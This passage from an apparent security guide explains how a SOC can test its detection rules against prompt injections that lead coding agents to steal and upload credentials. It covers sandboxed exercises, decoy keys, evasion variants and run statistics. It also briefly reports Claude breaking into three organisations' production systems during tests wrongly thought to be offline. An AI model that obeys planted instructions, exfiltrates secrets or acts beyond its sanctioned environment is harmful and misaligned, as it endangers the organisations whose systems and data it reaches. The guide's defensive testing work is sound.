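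The SOC should store the date of the last test and the ATT&CK version with each cell. It should mark combinations that can't occur as not applicable and leave them out of the denominator. If something a cell depends on changes, such as the agent's version, a log field or an exclusion, the SOC should return that cell to an earlier state. Someone has to keep the table up to date, so a small team may do better tracking seven techniques accurately than trying to track all 706.

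## Testing whether the rules fire

To fill in a coverage table accurately, a SOC has to make each behaviour happen and see which alerts arrive. Coding agents make this harder because the same planted text may lead to a theft in one run and a refusal in the next. The SOC therefore needs a test environment it can rebuild many times, and enough runs to distinguish a weak rule from chance variation.

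### Setting up a safe exercise

In a successful test, a real agent steals something, so the environment has to make the theft harmless. Telling the agent to stay within bounds isn't enough. In three of the Claude incidents described earlier, Anthropic wrongly believed that the test environment was offline, and Claude broke into the production systems of three organisations. Before each exercise, a tester can check for this mistake in a minute by trying to open an outside website from the test machine.

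NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from three US government agencies, recommends single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network destinations and a way to stop the agent quickly. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but the same precautions suit this kind of test. A SOC could proceed as follows:

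1. Write down the expected log event and alert for each step of the attack. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents*, a guide from a company that makes software for testing AI applications, also recommends listing in advance what the agent may read, change and contact.
2. Build a disposable laptop with the company's usual EDR, and a cloud account with no connection to production. The laptop should reach only the model provider, the log collectors, the test cloud account and a server that stands in for the attacker's.
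3. Plant decoy credentials where the real ones would be, with a different value for each run. If a decoy then turns up on the test server, the tester knows which run it came from.
4. Install the agent version that developers use, with the same approval mode and managed settings, and give it an ordinary request such as getting the tests running. Leave out any reminder to be careful, because developers wouldn't include one.
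5. Keep two sets of logs. The SIEM should receive only what production machines send, or rules may fire on fields that they won't have in real use. A separate store should keep the prompts, tool output and full model requests, so that the tester can establish what actually happened.
6. Record each step and alert, then destroy the laptop. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* warns that decoys and altered files from one test can contaminate the results of the next.

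If a test replaces a harmful action with a harmless one, the replacement must produce the same events as the original would. For example, if the agent sends the decoy key to a program on the same laptop, a rule that detects connections to unfamiliar destinations may have nothing to match.

| Harmful effect | Stand-in | Event it must still cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent steals an AWS key | A key to a test account that holds only made-up files | A read of the usual credentials file |
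| The agent uploads the key | An upload to the SOC's own server | A connection to an unfamiliar destination |
| The agent adds a program that starts at login | A LaunchAgent that only writes the time to a file | A new file in the LaunchAgents folder |
| The agent deletes a database | An empty database in the test account | The deletion in CloudTrail |

Rules that compare an event with past activity need extra care in testing. The laptop rule in the running example looks for destinations that no company agent has contacted in 30 days, so a test server counts as new only in the first run. The tester should give the server a new name for each run, and a new address if the rule compares addresses. The cloud rule fires too easily on a newly created key, because the key has no history and every network looks unfamiliar. Making a few ordinary calls from the laptop with that key before the test gives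 the rule a history to compare against.

The record of one run might look like this, with invented times in minutes and seconds. The tester plays the attacker in the last two steps.

| Step | Proof that it happened | Time in run | Alert | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loads the planted line | Copy of the model request | 0:12 | None | – |
| The agent opens the decoy credentials file | EDR file event | 0:48 | Low severity: `secret_read` | 1:50 |
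| The agent sends the key to the test server | The server's log | 0:57 | High severity: secret read, then new destination | 5:30 |
| The tester takes on a role from another network | CloudTrail | 20:00 | None | – |
| The tester reads decoy customer files | CloudTrail | 22:00 | High severity: new network, then data read | 9:10 |

The first alert that an analyst would probably open arrived five and a half minutes after the key was exfiltrated. That was early enough to revoke the key in this run because the tester waited 19 minutes before using it, but an attacker with a script could have used it within seconds.

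### Replaying commands or running the agent

A tester can produce the events in three ways, which answer different questions:

| Method | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the command by hand or from a script | Whether the logs arrive and the rule's conditions work | The agent's process ancestry and records, and exclusions for agents |
| Ask the agent openly to do it | The same, plus ancestry, agent records and exclusions | Whether planted text would work, and what the agent would choose to do |
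| Plant text and give the agent an ordinary task | The whole chain | Any step that the agent doesn't reach |

Replay takes little effort and gives nearly the same result each time, so it is the best way to find a missing log field or a faulty condition. But a command typed into an ordinary terminal has no agent among its ancestor processes, so a rule that depends on `AgentId` shouldn't fire, and a rule that excludes agents may fire in the test but miss a real attack. Openly asking the agent to run the command fixes both problems without needing a successful injection.

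Ready-made test commands also need checking against the rule. Atomic Red Team, the test library that supplied AIShellJack's payloads, has several for stored credentials, listed on the page *T1552.001*. The first searches the disk for AWS credentials files but never opens one. Neither laptop rule from the running example would fire if an agent ran it, because the simple rule looks for the file's full path in the command and `secret_read` needs a process to open the file. A SOC might conclude that both rules are broken when the test covers a different implementation of the technique. Another test looks for GitHub credentials under `/home`. The page lists it as suitable for macOS, but Macs keep home folders under `/Users`, so the test would probably find nothing on a Mac.

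The opposite mistake is to build the test from the rule. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) put each rule's first keyword into a log line and checked that the rule fired. As the paper acknowledges, a perfect score on that test shows only that the software evaluates rules correctly. It doesn't show that a rule would detect an attack the rule's author hadn't seen.

Planting text is the only method that tests the delivery route and the agent's own choice of commands. When Li and colleagues re-created the poisoned-ticket attack on Cursor, they started with an email that automatically became a Jira ticket. ADR flagged the injection, the credential access and the outbound transfer. Testing the transfer alone would not have shown that ADR could detect the two earlier steps.

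It makes sense to use the methods in the table's order. If a rule fails on replay, there is little point in running 20 agent sessions to learn the same thing.

### Refusals and blocked commands

A run in which the agent refuses the planted instruction can't test the rule, because there is no malicious tool call for the rule to match. Suppose a tester runs an attack 20 times. The agent refuses in 8 runs and carries out the attack in 12, and the rule fires in 9 of those 12. The detection rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Counting refusals as detections would give 17 out of 20, or 85%, and that figure could rise if the agent refused more often, even if the rule got worse.

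The refusals are still worth reporting, as a separate figure for how often the attack worked. But the SOC shouldn't rely on them, because in tests by Fu and colleagues, two attacks that had never worked on commercial products began to succeed after rewording. If the agent refuses every time, the rule is untested in that scenario, and the tester should use an open request or a replay instead.

Several other outcomes need their own entries:

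- If EDR or a hook blocks the command and raises an alert, the SOC detected and prevented that step.
- If it blocks the command silently, the SOC prevented the step but did not detect it.
- If the agent only says that it would send the file, nothing has left the laptop. Promptfoo treats this kind of stated willingness as weaker evidence than a logged command or a decoy that turns up somewhere it shouldn't be.
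- If the logs needed to judge the run never arrived, the tester should find out why. A failure of the production export counts as a missed detection, while a failure of the tester's own recording makes the run invalid.

### The available tools

No tool tests the whole path from the planted text to the alert in the SIEM. Most either attack an AI system and evaluate its response, or run ordinary attack commands and leave the SOC to check for alerts.

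MITRE's Secure AI project belongs to the first group so far. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project's initial scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code uses Ansible playbooks, which are scripts for setting up and running systems, and lets a tester swap in different models. MITRE planned to release the code on GitHub and integrate it through new plugins into Caldera, its software for automating attack tests. By early December 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page listed no announcement of the release or the integration. A chatbot scenario could help a SOC test rules on prompts, but a chatbot without a shell or access to a developer's files can't produce the editor and terminal events that most of the rules here need.

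Caldera has a plugin for attacks on AI systems, MITRE ATLAS's *ARSENAL*, but it covers an older kind. Its actions include finding TensorFlow model files and reaching TorchServe, which serves models over a network. Caldera can also run ordinary commands on a test laptop through a small program it installs there. The parent process would then be that program rather than the coding agent, so this is still a replay.

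Atomic Red Team has more than 1,500 tests for individual ATT&CK techniques. Brosnan's *How AI can streamline your security testing* describes an MCP server that lets an AI assistant find a test and run it on a lab machine, though running tests is off by default. An assistant that is also connected to the SIEM through a separate MCP server can check whether an alert fired. If Claude Code starts the Atomic Red Team server on the same laptop, the test commands descend from Claude Code, and rules based on ancestry may fire because of the testing tool. The tester should therefore check the recorded ancestry before drawing conclusions.

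A SOC can test the AWS half of an attack with Stratus Red Team, which Datadog says runs an attack step with a single command. Wazuh, a security-monitoring platform, describes how the tool creates what the attack needs, runs the attack, returns to the starting state and finally deletes the infrastructure. This works well for testing CloudTrail rules, but it involves no laptop or coding agent, so it doesn't test whether an analyst could trace the stolen key back to either.

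AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tests several layers of an AI system. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its scanners for exposed AI servers, MCP servers and skill files, its test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and its red-teaming tool for agents. The red-teaming tool converses with an agent and tries four kinds of attack: data leakage, tool abuse, indirect injection and authorisation bypass. Where possible, it looks for objective proof. For example, it gets the agent to fetch a page containing a known token and confirms the flaw only if the token appears in the reply.

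For a SOC, the tool's design has three drawbacks:

- It simulates indirect injection by putting a fake document in the conversation. That doesn't test delivery through a repository, an error message or a real MCP server.
- It judges success from the agent's reply. An agent that sends out a key and then gives a normal answer could pass.
- It stops looking for a type of flaw after confirming one instance, so it can show that an attack is possible but can't measure how often it works.

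A SOC could still run the tool against an agent on a monitored test laptop and search the SIEM for records of what the agent did. The tool connects to agents through web interfaces and model APIs, so a coding agent in a terminal would probably need a wrapper.

Promptfoo is closer to what this kind of exercise needs. It has 13 groups of tests for coding agents, including tests for instructions hidden in repositories or terminal output, reads of protected files and unauthorised network connections. It can collect command traces and compare them with a test server's log. It grades the agent rather than the SOC's rules, so someone still has to match each confirmed action with the alerts in the SIEM.

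### How many runs are enough

A single run of an agent shows only one of several possible outcomes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that a code-generation test isn't deterministic even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model favour its most likely output.

A confidence interval shows how much a detection rate could owe to luck. The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. If the rule fires in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is

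(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. For 18 alerts in 20 runs, *p* is 0.9 and the interval is about 70% to 97%. The SOC could reasonably say that the rule usually fires in this scenario, but not that it detects 90% of such attacks.

| Runs in which the rule fired | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
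| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

A rule's detection rate should count only runs in which the agent carried out the attack step. If the agent complies 60% of the time, a tester needs about 33 runs to get 20 usable ones.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If a rule fired in 18 of 20 runs before a change and 14 of 20 afterwards, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time. For a drop to 9 of 20, the probability is about 0.6%. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) reports a live test with Caldera in which at least 94.1% of the rules from its new method detected their attacks, compared with 86.7% for an existing method. But the existing method had only 15 applicable rules, of which 13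 detected their attacks, so the interval for its rate is 62% to 96%. The test can't establish that the new rules are more reliable, although the new method did produce more than three times as many applicable rules.

Detecting small changes takes far more data than most SOCs will collect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement in a coding agent takes about 9 runs of a 500-task benchmark, or 4,500 attempts, and that detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36 runs. A SOC should look for rules that have stopped working and ignore differences of a few points.

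Repeating a scenario gives little information about how a rule will do on other scenarios. Suppose a tester runs 10 scenarios 20 times each, and the rule fires every time in eight of them and never in the other two. Treating this as 160 successes in 200 independent runs gives an interval of 74% to 85%. For predicting how the rule will do on other scenarios, the sample is 8 successes out of 10, and the interval is 49% to 94%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a similar problem in code benchmarks, where pooling repeated runs misstated the uncertainty by a factor of about two. Once each scenario has enough runs to show whether the rule works there, the tester learns more from adding scenarios.

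False alarms need a different calculation, because a good rule may raise none during the test. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so zero false alarms in 60 ordinary runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. In the earlier example with one attack per 1,000 sessions, half of the alerts would be real only if the rule fired on no more than one ordinary session in 1,280. To show that, the SOC would need about 3,840 ordinary sessions without a false alarm. A lab exercise is unlikely to reach that number, so the SOC should run the rule silently on real developers' telemetry instead.

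### What to report

Reporting detection for each step is more useful than giving one score for the whole attack, because an alert on the stolen key leads to a very different outcome from an alert on the copied customer data. For each step, the report should give the number of runs that reached it, the number with an alert, and the interval. It should count low-severity records separately if no analyst would normally open them.

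Time to alert is the time between the action and the alert reaching the analysts' queue. Both the median and the slowest time are worth reporting, since an average can hide one run in which the logs arrived an hour late. If the delay is long, timestamps for the log's arrival and the rule's next search will show whether it came from late logs or from the wait for the next search.

A manager can estimate the work a rule will create from its false alarms per developer per week. If a rule runs silently for two weeks on the machines of 300 developers and raises 90 false alarms, the rate is 90 ÷ 600, or 0.15 per developer per week, which is 45 a week across the company. Somebody has to investigate at least a sample of the alerts before counting them as false. If the rule raised no false alarms in those two weeks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 600, or 0.005 per developer per week,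 which is 1.5 a week across the company.

Testing the rule on unseen variants shows whether it detects a behaviour or only the examples its author had. One person can prepare the variants, drawing on AIShellJack's payloads, and keep them from the rule's author until the test. Useful changes include having the agent use a built-in tool instead of a shell, uploading the decoy to a test account on a code host, and waiting more than ten minutes between the theft and the upload. The last two exploit known limits of the sequence rule in the running example and should evade it. Once the author has corrected the rule for a variant, that variant is no longer unseen and belongs with the routine tests.

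### When to test again

A result applies to the combination of agent, model, settings and rules that the SOC tested. The following schedule is a suggestion:

| Change | Why the result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New agent version | File names, process ancestry or exported fields may change | Open requests for every rule that identifies the agent |
| New model | The model may refuse less often or choose other commands | Planted-text runs, including unseen variants |
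| New permission setting or MCP server | The agent may reach new data or act without approval | Planted-text runs for the steps that the change affects |
| New exclusion | It may hide an attack along with the false alarms | Every test that the excluded rule used to pass, run through the agent |
| New EDR sensor, log format or SIEM query | Records may arrive late or without a field | Replays, then one open request per rule |
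| No known change | A log source may have failed, or a vendor may have changed a hosted model | A few automated checks each week and the full exercise each quarter |

Agents may update too often for the SOC to run a full exercise each time. It can instead run a short check after each update, such as asking the agent to read a decoy file three times. If the update broke the rule completely, the rule will not fire on the first run. If the update cut the detection rate to 50%, the rule would still fire on all three runs 12.5% of the time, so the quarterly exercise remains necessary. When a check fails, the SOC should return the affected cells in the coverage table to an earlier state until it finds the cause.
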